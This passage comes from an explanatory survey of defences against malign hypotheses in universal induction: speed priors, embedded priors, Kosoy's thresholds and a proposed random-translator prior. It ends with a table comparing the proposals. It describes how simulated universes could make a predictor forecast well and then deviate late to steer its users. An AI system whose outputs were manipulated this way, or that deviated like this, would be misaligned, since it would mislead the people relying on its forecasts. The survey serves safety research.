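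The rule also works only if someone can answer the predictor's questions. A demonstrator can always say what she would do, but nobody can tell the engineer at the dam whether the flood will come tomorrow. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for ordinary sequence prediction, where the leftover probability amounts to declining to forecast. Declining avoids a confident error, but it leaves the engineer without a forecast on the day it matters most. Christiano raised a related worry that many careful systems might all stop to ask at the same time.

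### Penalising slow programs

Another approach is to penalise long running times, so that the simulators' programs have less weight from the start. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, notes that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposes a prior that doesn't. Cut-off induction is a blunter version that excludes programs that run past the time limit and doesn't penalise the rest.

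Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a variant of the speed prior and prove that it can predict data from any source whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length. Computing the prior takes doubly exponential time, and a doubly exponential quantity such as $2^{2^n}$ already has 309 digits at $n=10$.

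Speed priors are precisely defined, but it isn't clear that they would stop the simulators. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that a hypothesis could invoke the simulators' universe without running it, by reasoning abstractly about what such a universe would contain, much as people do. That reasoning could be short and fast. One reader doubted this, since the hypothesis would still have to work out what the simulators chose to send. A harsh enough penalty on computation would probably work. The post mentions neural networks in which every step of the computation needs its own separately set parameters, so that extra computation always requires extra bits. But a harsh penalty, like the time limit in cut-off induction, also rules out honest hypotheses that are slow.

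### Priors for a predictor that is part of the world

Wyeth traced the simulators' advantage to the fact that universal induction doesn't expect to be running on a computer, so the obvious correction is a prior that does. Several embedded predictors have been defined exactly, although not all were designed for this purpose. With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to its own class of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider the agent built this way an underrated approach to embeddedness, partly because an algorithm can approximate it more closely with more running time. They see its main limitation as its assumption of unlimited computing power. They are less convinced by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's model, in which the agent is only a collection of bits inside the environment's computation, because it assumes so little. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism, described earlier,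 is also a formal theory.

A prior can include worlds that contain the predictor and still give them too little weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that its convergence result would also hold for a simpler prior, in which each extra bit divides a program's weight by three instead of two. A designer therefore can't use long-run convergence to decide which prior to use, and the simulators' lead depends on that choice.

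The proposals aimed directly at the lead are much less developed. A reader of *Some problems with making induction benign* suggested letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code in few bits, so that "find the place where this code is running" would be a short pointer. But simulators who run the code can use the same pointer, and so can those who build real planets as "zoos" and intervene on them at the right moment. The post considers giving more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe, which would favour an original planet over a zoo. But the designer would have to specify which parts of the universe matter before the predictor had learned anything, and simulators could exploit any mistake. The post is pessimistic about getting this right.

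In the discussion of Cohen's post, Kosoy sketched a prior that separates physics from the rules that turn physics into observations. It draws the physics from the universal prior, then draws a large number $n$, builds a simple machine with $n$ internal states wired at random, and passes the output of the physics through that machine. Every hypothesis loses prior weight for specifying a large machine, so a world with an easily read channel should no longer have much more weight than a world with a badly placed camera. Kosoy hoped to prove that two observers in one universe with the same information would reach similar conclusions, but gave no proof.

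Christiano had tried something similar and found that the translator could be used to pick out a chosen program from a giant world that runs every possible program. Kosoy replied that this needs a particular wiring, which is less likely than having that program as the physics. Christiano remained uneasy about any attempt to write down the right prior, since simulators could exploit any difference between the written prior and the right one. Kosoy thought most such differences would be harmless, because simulators from the worlds that a biased prior favours would tend to share the bias and aim at the wrong targets. Christiano preferred a predictor that could notice any improvement on its prior that a simulator could notice, but nobody in the discussion knew how to build one.

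### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Feedback from the forecast | Influence by a single hypothesis | Late deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden forecasts | Removed from training if nothing leaks | No leverage on hidden days; side channels remain | Not addressed; most false forecasts go untested |
| Conditional forecasts | Removed if the condition covers every route | Shifts to the choice of action | Not addressed |
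| Set-valued answers | Remains, but a fixed rule replaces the choice of fixed point | Can still distort the estimated reactions | Not addressed |
| Agreement rule | Actions may change later situations; choice of fixed point not addressed | Small while the program keeps the true model | Blocked with high probability, if someone can answer |
| Kosoy's thresholds | Not addressed | Blocked if malign weight is below $\varepsilon$ | Blocked on the same condition; about $\varepsilon/\delta$ extra questions |
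| Time penalties | Not addressed | Weakens slow simulations, perhaps not abstract reasoners | Not addressed |
| Embedded priors | Consistent forecasts with a reflective oracle, but no rule for choosing one | May shrink the simulators' lead; the direct proposals are sketches | A smaller lead allows fewer errors, but one may be enough |
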